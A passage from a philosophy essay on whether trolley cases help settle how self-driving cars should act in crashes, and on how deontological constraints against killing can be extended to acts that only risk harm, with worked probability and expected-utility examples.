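She also distrusts the verdicts. She finds that most opponents of consequentialism have no clear intuitions when a case has no identifiable victims or certain, close-up harm, so they may be wrong about what they were reacting to in the footbridge case. This is a serious problem for anyone who offers a trolley principle as a complete account of when we may harm others, but less serious for someone who thinks the principle covers one part of the subject and expects to need another for risk.

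Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, doubt that the parts can be joined so easily. They imagine a car with five passengers and a heavy truck that suddenly veers into its path. The car can save the five only by swerving onto the pavement, where it would hit an elderly pedestrian. The scenario resembles a trolley case, but its outcomes are uncertain. The car cannot determine the truck's weight or whether its driver will brake half a second before the crash, and it can only estimate how slippery the road is. The passengers' chances depend on their age, health and seat belts, and the pedestrian may step out of the way.

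Many people would refuse to swerve if the pedestrian were certain to die. Nyholm and Smids ask what these people would say if the chance of killing him were 10 percent, or 1 percent. At 1 percent, many would probably swerve, and no trolley case involves such a judgment. Nyholm and Smids conclude that reasoning about risk is "categorically different" from reasoning about known facts, because a risk concerns what could happen even if it never does.

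That conclusion is stronger than the example supports. A 99 percent chance of killing the pedestrian is hardly a different kind of moral problem from a certainty of killing him, and someone who accepts a 1 percent chance but not a certainty may just be giving the same harm less weight when it is less likely. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* reasonably argues that critics must identify a difference that blocks the inference from one sort of case to the other, and lack of realism alone does not block it.

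Nyholm and Smids identify two other differences from trolley cases. Engineers, lawyers and citizens plan a car's behaviour together and in advance, with no limit on what they may consider, and they must also settle who will be responsible for a crash. Both differences are good reasons not to treat a trolley verdict as a finished policy, but neither shows that the verdict is irrelevant to the planning.

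### Whether a car could choose, and whether it should

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that a car could ever be in the tram driver's position. As Keeling (2019) summarises his reasoning in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, a car going slowly enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to face such a dilemma, and a car going too fast to avoid a crash is unlikely to have enough control to choose whom to hit. This is a claim about probability, and there may be speeds in between at which a car can still steer but cannot stop in time.

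Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that even then the car should brake in a straight line. A rolling tyre grips the road by static friction, which is stronger than the friction of a sliding tyre but has a limit that braking and steering must share. A car that steers hard must therefore brake less, and hit something at a higher speed, or begin to skid. Nobody can predict where a skidding car will go, and it may crash sideways, which is far more dangerous for the driver. In figures that Davnall cites, an impact at 30 miles an hour kills 3 percent of drivers when it is head-on and 25 percent when another vehicle strikes the side.

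A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. Braking and steering forces act at right angles, so they share the grip according to

braking² + steering² ≤ maximum².

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and is 10 metres from a pedestrian in its path. If it brakes in a straight line, it will hit them at about 21 km/h. If it uses 60 percent of its grip for steering, 80 percent remains for braking, and after 10 metres it will still be travelling at about 29 km/h. A pedestrian's risk of death rises steeply with speed, and one study Davnall cites found it more than five times as high at 50 km/h as at 30.

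But a difference of 8 km/h would not obviously outweigh a difference between five people and one. Davnall answers that the car cannot rely on those numbers of people. Its sensors may miss a person standing behind another when viewed from the side. They cannot tell who is frail, and schoolchildren in the road may leap back onto the pavement just as the car swerves towards it. The case for always braking therefore depends as much on sensor limits as on tyre physics, and better sensors would weaken it. Davnall limits the solution to present and near-future technology and to single-vehicle crashes. The truck case remains "absurdly complex", and Davnall only tentatively recommends braking there.

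Braking in a straight line may also keep the total risk low while leaving most of it with whoever is in front of the car. Anyone applying Noah Goodall's risk-management approach to crashes has to answer moral questions such as whether that is fair.

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, objects to the picture of a single choice. Roff expects self-driving cars to use something like a partially observed Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly without seeing everything around it. At each step, the car is in some state that it cannot observe completely. It holds a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and chooses an action. The action changes the state and brings new sensor readings, and the car updates its belief. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every belief. In reinforcement learning, the car learns a policy that makes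 the expected total reward as high as possible:

E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …]

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A car approaching a parked van can slow down before its sensors can detect whether a child is behind the van. Slowing down gives it a better view and shortens its stopping distance. A trolley case begins when it is too late to take such precautions.

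Roff adds that engineers could not teach a car the right response to a trolley case without first deciding what that response is. The car would need hundreds or thousands of practice episodes, each with a reward attached, and "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help." This helps the defenders of trolley cases, because if the mathematics cannot supply the rewards, people have to argue about them, and philosophers devised trolley cases for such arguments. Roff, however, thinks the moral scrutiny belongs on the objectives that engineers choose.

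### Keeling's replies

Keeling starts from what he calls the moral design problem, the question of which values a car's decision-making algorithm should reflect. He groups the objections to trolley cases into four arguments and names each one.

The Not Going to Happen Argument infers that trolley cases are irrelevant from the premise that cars will not encounter them. Keeling grants the premise for the sake of argument and denies that the conclusion follows. It would follow only if nothing but real encounters could be relevant, and he offers the ideal gas law as a counterexample:

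*PV* = *nRT*

where *P* is the pressure of a gas, *V* its volume, *n* the amount of gas, *R* a constant and *T* the absolute temperature. An ideal gas consists of particles that take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, yet the law describes many real gases well. In the same way, Keeling suggests, trolley cases may show how a property such as killing, as opposed to letting die, affects whether an act is permissible, and real crashes can have that property too.

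Comparing trolley cases to the gas law overstates what trolley cases can do. Physicists know where the gas law works because they can measure real gases, and they know that it fails for a gas close to condensing. Nobody can measure permissibility in a real crash and check it against a trolley verdict. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, thinks trolley cases are more like laboratory experiments than models, and Kamm also compares them to experiments. That comparison is better because an experiment can isolate one factor and refute a general claim about it, even if nobody yet knows how strong the factor is outside the laboratory.

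In Keeling's best example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If a self-driving car brakes, the motorcyclist will hit the pedestrians and kill them. If the car accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill him but deflect him away from them. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake, so harm cannot be the only thing that matters. He uses the example against De Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez, who had called avoiding harm the "main safety goal" for any driver. This is a little unfair to them, since a main goal need not be the only one, but the example counts against the view that a car must always minimise deaths.

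According to the Impossible Deliberation Argument, trolley verdicts are useless to engineers because they are explicit rules, while self-driving cars rely on neural networks that learn their behaviour from data. Keeling accepts that this objection is decisive against the collision optimisation algorithms that some philosophers have designed, which take a trolley case as input and return the actions that the car may perform. Derek Leben's algorithm, for instance, compares everyone's chance of survival under each action and picks the action whose lowest chance is highest. If braking gives two people chances of 0.2 and 0.9 and swerving gives them 0.6 and 0.5, the algorithm selects swerving. But a car may not even know how many people the crash will affect, let alone how likely each is to survive, and such algorithms require a style of programming that engineers do not use.

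Keeling defends a more modest use of trolley cases, which he thinks can help to find a criterion of rightness. Such a criterion explains what makes acts right, while a decision procedure is a method for choosing what to do. A utilitarian, for example, can hold that only welfare matters and still advise people to be grateful and kind without calculating. On Keeling's view, engineers, philosophers and others can consult the criterion when they design the car. As an example, he gives a principle of Kamm's that forbids killing one person merely as a causal means to saving more, but can permit a death that results from the event that saves them. Keeling does not explain how such a principle would get into a neural network, though the rewards in Roff's model are one obvious place for it.

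Himmelreich also makes the Wrong Question Argument. He argues that because people disagree about moral principles and cars need broad public acceptance, we should look for a social compromise instead of a moral answer. Keeling agrees that acceptance is necessary but denies that it is enough, because the public might accept an immoral rule. He adds that laws against theft and murder rest partly on moral arguments, and most people accept them. The analogy gives only limited support, since people disagree far more about whom a car should save than about whether murder is wrong. But Keeling also allows that the problem is partly one of social choice, so the two positions are not far apart.

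The remaining objection, the Moral Difference Argument, has two versions. The simpler one is that trolley cases omit things that matter in real crashes, such as who caused the danger and whether a manufacturer has special duties to its passengers. Keeling replies that the relevance of one factor does not make another irrelevant. He is right, though a factor may carry less weight once others are present. The better version is Nyholm and Smids's claim about risk, which Keeling needs a formal model to answer.

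### Separating values from probabilities

Keeling uses the standard model of decisions under risk, which has these parts:

- a set of possible worlds *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ, exactly one of which is actual;
- a set of acts, each of which leads to one outcome in each world, written *a*(*w*ᵢ);
- a credence function *cr*, which gives the car's degree of belief that a world is the actual one;
- a utility function *u*, which assigns a number to the moral value of each outcome.

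The best-known rule for choosing is to take the act with the highest expected utility, which is the expected value from Jill's case in this notation:

EU(*a*) = Σ *cr*(*w*ᵢ) × *u*(*a*(*w*ᵢ))

In one example, a car approaches a crossing where a pedestrian may step out. Assume that a short delay has a utility of −1, a death has a utility of −10,000, and braking always prevents the death.

| | Pedestrian steps out | Pedestrian waits |
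|---|---|---|
| Brake | −1 | −1 |
| Continue | −10,000 | 0 |

Braking has an expected utility of −1. Continuing has an expected utility of −10,000 times the credence that the pedestrian will step out, so the car should brake if that credence is above one in 10,000.

In this model, certainty is the special case in which the car assigns a credence of 1 to the actual world. Keeling replies to Nyholm and Smids that risk adds the problem of how to combine utilities across worlds but does not change the question of what has utility. Trolley cases help with that question. For example, they can show whether an outcome in which the car kills someone is worse than one in which it lets someone die, because Keeling counts the kind of act performed as part of the outcome. Sensors and statistics supply the credences, and a separate rule deals with the risk.

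The model can also accommodate Roff's point about sequences if each "act" is a whole driving policy. Slowing down early is then part of a better policy, although we would still learn nothing about that from a single trolley case.

Davnall calls the separation "untenable" in reply to a similar proposal by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wanted to ask first which acts would be wrong if we knew all the relevant facts, and to deal with risk afterwards. Davnall borrows an example from Fried in which a city is deciding whether to build a sports stadium. Any large construction project carries a small risk of death. If we treat the deaths as certain, the question becomes whether some people may die so that others can watch sport, but the council's actual decision is whether to build and how much to spend on safety.

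Keeling's model can easily represent the stadium example formally, with each safety budget as a different act and both deaths and enjoyment as parts of the outcomes. But the example exposes a gap in what trolley cases can contribute. Almost everyone would say that a stadium is not worth a certain death, but this shows only that the death is worse than the loss of the stadium. The council needs to know how much worse it is to decide which risks to accept.

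In the truck case, a verdict under certainty leaves open how much risk to the pedestrian is acceptable. Suppose the five passengers will certainly die if the car stays in its lane and will certainly live if it swerves. Let killing the pedestrian have a utility of −*K* and letting the five die −*L*. For someone who would not swerve if the pedestrian were sure to die, *K* is greater than *L*. If the pedestrian's chance of death is *p*, swerving is better whenever *p* is below *L*/*K*. If *K* is 1.25 times *L*, swerving is better at any risk below 80 percent. If *K* is 50 times *L*, the limit is 2 percent. Both ratios give the same verdict under certainty, so we can narrow the range of *K*/*L* only by asking about risky cases, as Nyholm and Smids do. Someone who accepts a 1 percent risk but refuses 10 percent implies that *K* is between 10 and 100 times *L*.

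Keeling claims only that trolley cases identify which properties the utility function should track, so this does not refute him. But it means the weights have to come from elsewhere, and judgments about risk are an obvious source.

### Endangering someone without harming them

The separation is even harder to defend if risk is one of the properties that make an act wrong. Fried quotes Thomson's example of playing Russian roulette on someone without their knowledge. Thomson pulls the trigger of a six-chamber gun holding one bullet, and nothing happens. She did not find it obvious that she had infringed any of the victim's rights.

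Almost everyone would agree that pulling the trigger was wrong, and Keeling's model implies the same. If the victim's death has a utility of −*D* and the game is worth nothing, pulling the trigger has an expected utility of −*D*/6, and not pulling it has zero. The lucky result makes no difference, because the model evaluates the act on what the shooter knew. Fried would agree with this much. She argues that imposing a risk and imposing a harm are the same conduct, viewed before the outcome is known (ex ante) and after (ex post). A theory that condemns an act only once its outcome is known cannot guide anyone deciding whether to do it.

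Whether the separation holds depends on why pulling the trigger was wrong. If all of the wrongness comes from the death that might have followed, discounted by its probability, then the separation holds, because a trolley case could in principle show how bad the death is and the credences would give the probability.

The other answer is that the shooter wrongs the victim simply by exposing her to such a danger for no good reason, even if the chamber is empty. Nyholm and Smids mention this possibility in a footnote, as one of the difficult questions that trolley cases never raise. Keeling's broad notion of an outcome leaves room for it. We can give "she was endangered" a utility of −*r* in all six worlds, so that

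EU(pull) = −*D*/6 − *r*.

But *r* depends on the probability. It would be smaller if the gun had a thousand chambers, and zero if the shooter knew the gun was empty. So we could no longer fix the utilities before bringing in the credences.

Trolley cases could not reveal *r* either. To turn Russian roulette into a trolley case, we must stipulate the outcome. If everyone knows that the chamber is empty, the act is at most a tasteless joke, and if everyone knows that it is loaded, the act is murder. Neither version contains the wrong of endangering someone, so a philosopher who studied only cases whose outcomes are certain would never find that wrong and might conclude that it does not exist.

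A car overtakes a cyclist with ten centimetres to spare, and the cyclist rides home unhurt without ever noticing. If we stipulate that the car was certain to miss, most of the complaint about the overtaking disappears.

It is hard to say which answer is right. One reason to accept the second is that a victim who learned of the roulette years later would seem entitled to an apology, even though nothing had happened to her. But every driver exposes other people to some danger, and it would be absurd to say that each of them wrongs everyone they pass. A defender of the second answer can reply that only unjustified risks wrong people. That reply needs an account of which risks are justified, and Fried doubts that anyone has one that isn't a form of cost-benefit analysis.

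Someone who accepts the separation can use trolley cases much as Keeling proposes. If the motorcyclist case shows that killing is worse than letting die, that is a reason to make the utility function sensitive to the difference, whatever the probabilities are. But the cases do not determine the weights, and they cannot show that maximising expected utility is the right rule for handling risk.

Someone who rejects the separation can learn less from trolley cases, but can still use them as counterexamples. The claim that only harm matters applies to outcomes that are certain as well as those that are risky, so a single convincing case with a certain outcome refutes it. But they cannot infer that a property is irrelevant because it makes no difference under certainty, or assume that a distinction remains as important when harm is unlikely.

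*Of Trolleys and Self-Driving Cars* is more pessimistic than this. It denies that the trolley problem gives any substantive guidance for programming cars, and draws from it only the methodological lesson that we should distrust intuitions about particular crash dilemmas and rely on more general judgments. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, calls Keeling's defence powerful and finds the comparison useful even where it fails, because listing the differences helps clarify what matters in real crashes. To judge the overtaking car, for example, we have to keep the chance of a collision in the case and ask how close the car may pass, at what speed and for what reason.

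## Moral constraints when harm is only probable

The constraint against killing forbids pushing the man off the footbridge, but it doesn't settle whether a driver may overtake a cyclist when doing so has a one in ten thousand chance of killing her. Most deontologists want to keep the constraint and still allow ordinary driving, so they need a version that covers acts that merely risk killing someone.

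The problem is hardest for absolutists, who hold that no amount of good can justify breaking certain constraints. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out their options. They could forbid any act with some chance of killing, but that would rule out driving, as Fried complained, and nearly everything else. They could forbid only acts that are certain to kill, but then the constraint would rarely apply, because people are rarely certain outside philosophers' examples. The remaining option is to forbid acts whose probability of killing exceeds some threshold between these extremes.

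### A limit on the probability of killing

Suppose the constraint forbids any act with more than a 10 percent chance of killing an innocent person, while good results can justify smaller risks. Pushing the man off the footbridge, cutting up the surgeon's patient and framing the innocent man all carry a much higher risk than that, so the constraint forbids them, in line with the usual verdicts. The bystander may turn the trolley only if the constraint makes an exception for diverting a threat, but it would need that exception even if every outcome were certain.

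Foot's tram driver is a harder case for the rule because he will kill someone whichever track he takes. Both options are over the limit, so the rule gives him no reason to prefer killing one person to killing five. Lee-Stronach proves in *Morality, Uncertainty* that any absolutist rule that permits some risks, forbids others and judges each act without comparing it with the alternatives will sometimes fail to prefer the less wrongful of two acts.

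The best-known objection concerns risks that add up. Frank Jackson, who devised the case of Jill's three drugs, and Michael Smith illustrate it in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) with a case called Two Skiers. Two people are skiing down separate paths on a mountain. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and you can stop a skier only by shooting him dead. Under the moral theory you accept, you must kill people who attack others deliberately, but you are absolutely forbidden to kill people who endanger others by accident. You don't know whether either skier realises what he is doing. The deaths are as certain as in any trolley case, and the only uncertainty is whether shooting would break the constraint.

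Let the limit be 10 percent, and let each skier have a 6 percent chance of being innocent, independently of the other. Either shot alone is within the limit. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is

1 − 0.94² = 0.1164,

or 11.64 percent, which is over the limit. The rule permits each shot and forbids the pair.

A deontologist could reply that the test applies only to single acts. Jackson and Smith then suppose that you are a good enough marksman to kill both skiers with one bullet. That shot is a single act with an 11.64 percent risk, so the rule forbids it but permits killing the same two skiers with two bullets.

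In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney answers that firing one bullet can carry out two choices. Tarsney compares the shot to pressing a button that both tells a friend a white lie about his haircut and steals $1,000 from a large corporation for charity. Pressing the button carries out two decisions, and we can judge each separately. This answer works only if you could also have shot just one of the skiers. If you must shoot both or neither, you have a single choice, and the rule requires you to let twenty people die. Whether you may shoot both skiers would then depend on whether you could have shot only one, which Tarsney concedes is "extremely counterintuitive."

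Another reply is to apply the limit to the whole series of acts, so that the first shot uses up most of the permitted risk and rules out the second. Huemer tests this on criminal trials, because Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. He imagines a court that convicts only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the limit. With a limit of 10 percent, the court would have to be 99.99 percent sure of guilt, which is much stricter than any real court's standard. But if every conviction carried a 0.01 percent risk, the chance of having punished at least one innocent person would pass 10 percent after about 1,050 convictions, and the court would have to close.

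Counting only the risks each juror has personally taken leads to a different absurdity. A juror who had already convicted someone with a 4 percent chance of innocence would need stronger evidence in the next trial than a first-time juror hearing the same case. Lee-Stronach shows that measuring risk differently, for instance by expected harm or variance, doesn't solve the problem with a fixed limit. As long as the limit permits some risks, enough of them together will equal a risk it forbids.

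The probability threshold also needs a justification. Tarsney asks why a 27 percent chance of breaking a promise should be acceptable and a 28 percent chance forbidden, then tries to derive a limit instead of choosing one. In Tarsney's example, you have tickets to a game this afternoon but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise counts as infinitely good and breaking one as infinitely bad, while the afternoon's ordinary pleasures have finite value.

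| | You promised (50 percent) | You did not promise (50 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Help paint | +∞ | +5 |
| Go to the game | −∞ | +20 |

One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. Both options have a 50 percent chance of being worth at least 20. But helping is certain to be worth at least 5, while the game has only a 50 percent chance of that, and only helping can be infinitely good. Helping therefore dominates, and you ought to help. If the chance that you promised falls to 49 percent, the game becomes more likely than helping to be worth at least 20, and neither option dominates. The 50 percent threshold follows from comparing the two options, so nobody has to choose it.

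For killing, however, 50 percent is far too lax, because a judge could ignore the constraint against punishing the innocent whenever the defendant was slightly more likely to be guilty than not. Tarsney therefore treats 50 percent as the highest defensible limit and leaves room for stricter limits on other grounds, but those would again need a reason for choosing one number over another. The derivation also assumes that compliance is infinitely good. If leaving a man alone on a footbridge is merely required, and not infinitely good, then pushing him is not dominated at any risk short of certainty. Tarsney notes that enough further uncertainty about the value of the options can make this assumption unnecessary.

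### A limit for each person

*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) argues, in reply to Jackson and Smith, that the limit should apply to each possible victim separately. Deontologists usually think of rights as belonging to individuals, and neither skier has more than a 6 percent chance of being wronged. On this view, you may shoot both, whether with one bullet or two. A court may also keep convicting people for centuries, as long as no single defendant faces too high a risk of undeserved punishment.

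The separate limits keep the verdict on the footbridge, but they still condemn the tram driver on either track. They also go badly wrong when an act spreads risk over many people. Suppose the limit is 0.1 percent per person. An act that exposes 1,000 people to independent risks of 0.09 percent is then permissible if it does enough good, although the chance that somebody dies is

1 − 0.9991¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.59.

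An act that exposes one person to a 0.11 percent risk of death is forbidden, whatever good it would do. The permitted act has an expected toll of 0.9 deaths, about 800 times the forbidden act's toll of 0.0011.

In Huemer's own, more extreme example, the rule forbids any act with more than a 10 percent chance of killing a particular innocent person. A soldier in a just war can end it in several ways, each of which would save many more lives than it would take. One is to shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent civilian. Another is to let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people. Each inhabitant of the ten cities has a 10 percent chance of dying, so the rule allows the missile but forbids the shot.

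The same trick gets around the verdict on Transplant. Imagine a machine that draws one name from 1,001 healthy people, kills that person and distributes the organs, with no human decision after someone switches it on. Each person faces a risk just under 0.1 percent, so a risk limit of 0.1 percent does not forbid switching the machine on. A defender could say that each of them might reasonably accept such a small risk in return for the chance of a transplant, but that argument relies on what people can justify to one another and does not use the limit.

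Repeated risks to the same person bring back the original problem. Two independent 0.09 percent risks to one cyclist would each pass the test, but together they come to nearly 0.18 percent. Huemer concedes that such cases may be rarer than risks to different people, so the separate limits improve somewhat on a single total.

### Absolute priority

Absolutists can avoid fixed limits by ranking duties above all other considerations. Each available act gets one score for duty and another for ordinary value. The agent chooses the act with the best expected duty score and uses expected ordinary value only to break ties. Philosophers call this ordering lexicographic because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

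If each killing scores −1 on duty, the tram driver should turn, because −1 is better than −5. A bystander should not push the man off the footbridge, however many people are on the track below. Two Skiers produces no contradiction. Each shot has an expected duty score of −0.06 and holding fire scores zero, so you should shoot nobody.

This rule is already as strict as it can be about a single small risk, so repeated risks pose no extra problem for it. If an ambulance crew had one chance in a billion of killing a pedestrian by driving out, and no chance if they stayed at the station, the rule would require them to stay while their patients died. In reality staying also carries some tiny risk, but that makes the rule arbitrary instead of lenient, because the crew would have to choose whichever option had the lower chance of killing, even if the difference were one in a trillion and a thousand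 patients depended on the choice.

Lee-Stronach offers a rationale for such a strict ranking, which is that the value of doing good depends on not doing wrong. On this view, if we make a whole society happy by torturing a child, the happiness does nothing to justify what we did. The idea is attractive in that case, where the wrong is certain, but a tiny chance of hitting a pedestrian doesn't seem to cancel the value of an ambulance journey, especially when the crew arrives without hitting anyone.

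*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) keeps the ranking but rounds the expected duty score. If we round expected killings to the nearest 0.2, anything below 0.1 becomes zero, and whether the risk is worth taking then depends on ordinary value. An ordinary drive falls well below that threshold. Because Barrington rounds the expected number of killings and not the probability, a one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people still counts as 1,000 killings. A rule that ignored very small probabilities would disregard that risk, just as it would disregard a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person.

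Rounding doesn't remove the difficulty about series, however. Each shot in Two Skiers has 0.06 expected killings, which rounds to zero, but together they have 0.12, which rounds to 0.2. Barrington notices that an agent could divide one certain killing into *n* acts, each with a 1/*n* chance of causing the death, and suggests rounding more finely once the agent has taken some risk. This is close to the proposal that Huemer rejected for juries, because what an agent may do would again depend on the risks it had already taken.

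That dependence may be easier to accept in a machine, which can keep a log. Barrington wants to give AI systems constraints as a safeguard against faulty goals. An AI system that concludes it should kill millions of people is much more likely to have faulty goals than a good reason. One design pairs a program that maximises reward with another that vetoes any plan whose risk is too high. Another bases the reward on the risk taken as well as the result. For example, a painkiller might cure headaches but have a 50 percent chance of killing the patient. An ordinary learning system would receive a reward when the drug worked and a heavy penalty when it killed. Barrington's system would receive a penalty for prescribing it at all, "*even when it works*." With either design, someone still has to decide how much risk is too much, and a veto that examined each plan in isolation would allow any number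 of small risks.

Barrington also gives a case in which an act gets the same verdict if either of two outcomes is certain, but the opposite verdict if it is uncertain which will occur. Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber, and only one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is the first, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will let many other people die. If it is any other chamber, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and nobody else is in danger.

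| | First chamber loaded (1 percent) | Another chamber loaded (99 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Pull | Ronnie kills Amber | Amber gets a fright |
| Don't pull | Many people die | Nothing happens |

Ronnie's constraint would forbid him to pull the trigger if he knew that the first chamber was loaded, and he would have no reason to pull it if he knew that it wasn't. But he doesn't know, and a 1 percent risk rounds to zero, so he should pull the trigger if enough lives are at stake. This violates the sure-thing principle, which holds that if you ought to do something whether or not some fact is true, you ought to do it when you are unsure of the fact. Barrington accepts the violation on the ground that Ronnie has both a reason to pull and no constraint against it only when he is uncertain. If Barrington is right, verdicts on cases with certain outcomes do not determine the verdict on a risky case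 even when we know the probabilities, and Keeling's proposal to settle the values first and add the risk later cannot work for this kind of constraint.

### Bounded value

A constraint can also be absolute without being infinitely important. *Axiological absolutism and risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019) starts from the claim that one should always save a life rather than prevent any number of mild headaches, and argues that ordinary expected utility theory can represent such claims under risk. *Absolute Prohibitions Under Risk* (Black, 2020) is another source for this approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that each further unit of the less important good adds less value than the one before, so that the total never passes a fixed bound, and the more important consideration outweighs that bound.

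Suppose that saving lives is worth at most 100 in total and that killing an innocent person costs 1,000. Nobody may then kill one person for certain to save any number of others. But if *p* is the chance of killing and the rescue is certain to succeed, the expected utility of acting is at most

100 − 1,000*p*,

which is positive when *p* is below 10 percent. A large enough rescue can therefore justify any risk below 10 percent. The limit comes from the two values and falls for smaller rescues. If saving *n* lives is worth 100*n*/(*n* + 5), for example, saving five is worth 50 and justifies a risk of up to 5 percent.

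The account forbids the push on the footbridge and requires the tram driver to turn, since killing five is worse than killing one. It also implies that Ronnie should not pull the trigger. Pulling it loses 10 in expected utility (1 percent of 1,000) and causes a fright, while not pulling it loses at most 1 (1 percent of 100). In his case the benefit arises only if the trigger also kills Amber, so the low probability reduces the expected harm and the expected benefit by the same factor. I find no reversal in the account like the one that rounding produces, which is to its credit.

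Problems arise when rescues accumulate. Suppose that every ambulance call saves one life and carries one chance in 10,000 of killing a pedestrian. With the values above, the first rescue is worth about 16.7 and its expected harm is 0.1, so the crew should clearly go. But each further rescue is worth less, while the expected harm per call stays the same. After 66 rescues, the next life is worth slightly less than 0.1, and the crew would have to refuse the call. If we restart the count with every call, each call is permissible, but a plan to answer 10,000 of them is not, because its expected harm is 1,000 and its value is at most 100.

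Lee-Stronach sees that the bound needs defending, since it makes one person's rescue matter less when others have also benefited. The defense is again that wrongdoing reduces the value of the good that comes with it, though here only partly. That might explain why a rescue counts for less when it requires a killing, but not why the sixty-seventh patient should count for less than the first. A bound also leads to extreme caution about large benefits. With the same values, saving 95 people for certain is worth 95, which is more than a 94 percent chance of saving a billion, worth just under 94.

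Huemer would replace absolutism with a moderate view, on which some finite amount of good can outweigh a killing, and a killing counts for less when it is less likely, as in the truck case. If killing one person is as bad as letting 1,000 die, a 1 percent risk of killing is justified when it saves more than ten people. You should then shoot neither skier, because a 6 percent risk would require saving more than 60 people and each shot saves ten. Considering the shots together doesn't change this, because the number of people who must be saved and the number actually saved both double. The ambulance crew may answer every call, and the service as a whole is also justified, because it saves 10,000 people for each one it kills.

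The moderate view is the simplest way to handle repeated risks, and it still forbids pushing the man off the footbridge to save five. But it permits the push when more than 1,000 lives are at stake. Tarsney thinks that deontologists who accept this give up most of what made their view distinctive. Huemer replies that it is unclear what evidence favours an absolute constraint over a very strong one. The moderate view has no extra drawback for anyone who would push the man to save a city.

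### Double effect for risks

None of these accounts distinguishes risks an agent uses as a means from risks that are side effects. The doctrine of double effect does, and it might seem to let absolutists avoid the problem of risk altogether. If the constraint forbids only intended harm, a pilot who attacks a military target can be unsure whether civilians will die and still be sure that he doesn't intend their deaths.

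Huemer argues that the same problem of uncertainty arises when we ask who is innocent. He imagines a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrender. The pilot pleads that he never aimed at innocent people, since his plan would have worked just as well if everyone in the city had been a combatant. To reject this excuse, defenders of double effect must say that it is wrong to harm people intentionally when there is good reason to believe they are innocent. They then have to say how probable the victims' innocence must be, which is the question that arises in Two Skiers.

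Nelkin and Rickless (2023), in *Non-consequentialist principles under conditions of uncertainty*, defend a more modest version. They ask whether someone may lead an unsuspecting person onto the main track to save the five when he has only a small to moderate chance of dying. As Lillehammer summarises their answer, being put at risk is itself a harm, alongside injury and death, and innocent people have a right against it that other considerations can override. Harming people directly is harder to justify than harming them indirectly, and Nelkin and Rickless apply this difference to the harm of being at risk.

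Suppose that you can save five people from a trolley in either of two ways, each with a 10 percent chance of killing one man. You can divert the trolley onto a side track, where he will probably escape it, or you can lead him into its path so that his body stops it, which he will probably survive. A limit on risk would treat the two plans alike because the probabilities and the numbers are the same. On the probabilistic version of double effect, leading him into the trolley's path needs a stronger justification because that plan uses him. That seems right, and it extends the contrast between the bystander and footbridge cases to cases where death is unlikely. But the probabilistic version also fails in the lethal gas and loop cases, as the original does.

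Treating risk as a harm fits the view that Russian roulette wrongs its victim even when the chamber is empty, but it faces the same difficulty about ordinary drivers, who also impose risks on others. Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues write in *Trolley Problems Reimagined* that it is wrong, other things being equal, to impose "significant risk." Limiting the claim to significant risks excuses careful drivers, but it requires a threshold for what counts as significant, and a driver's many insignificant risks will eventually add up to a significant one.

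Nelkin and Rickless also argue that we should not expect the seriousness of the wrong to increase linearly with the risk. If it doesn't, dividing a risk can change the total wrong. Suppose that the wrong grows with the square of the risk. Exposing one person to a 10 percent risk then gives a wrong of 0.1² = 0.01, while exposing ten people to 1 percent each gives a total of 10 × 0.01² = 0.001. Spreading the risk makes the wrong ten times smaller, although the expected number of deaths is the same. An agent could get the same reduction by imposing the risk on a single person in ten instalments. If the wrong instead grows more slowly than the risk, dividing the risk increases the total wrong. Division makes no difference only if the wrong is proportional to the risk. Someone who rejects proportionality therefore has to explain why division matters, which is easier when it spreads the danger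 over different people than when it only postpones part of it.

*Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) tries to solve the problem by separating how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. A careful driver kills someone only if something abnormal happens, such as a brake failure, and this remains true however many journeys she makes. When a computer picks one of ten cities to destroy, nothing abnormal has to happen for it to pick any particular city, so everyone in all ten is at serious risk in this sense. That gives the right verdict on Huemer's missile. But a revolver with a million chambers and one bullet also counts as a serious risk, because nothing abnormal has to happen for it to fire the bullet, even though the chance of that may well be smaller than the chance of dying on a long drive.

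## When nobody knows who will be harmed

Huemer's missile and the machine that draws one of 1,001 names both kill people whom nobody could have identified beforehand. A limit on each person's risk permits using either, which seems to be a defect in the limit. But some acts of this kind improve everyone's chances of survival, and it is much less clear that a constraint should forbid those.

*People in Suitcases* (Kowalczyk, 2022) scales down a case by the philosopher Caspar Hare to three people. In Opaque Footbridge, A, B and C are trapped in separate suitcases. A trolley is heading for two of them, and the third is on a footbridge above the track. Someone has just shuffled the suitcases, so nobody knows who is where. You can push a lever that topples the suitcase off the footbridge, which will kill the person inside and stop the trolley.

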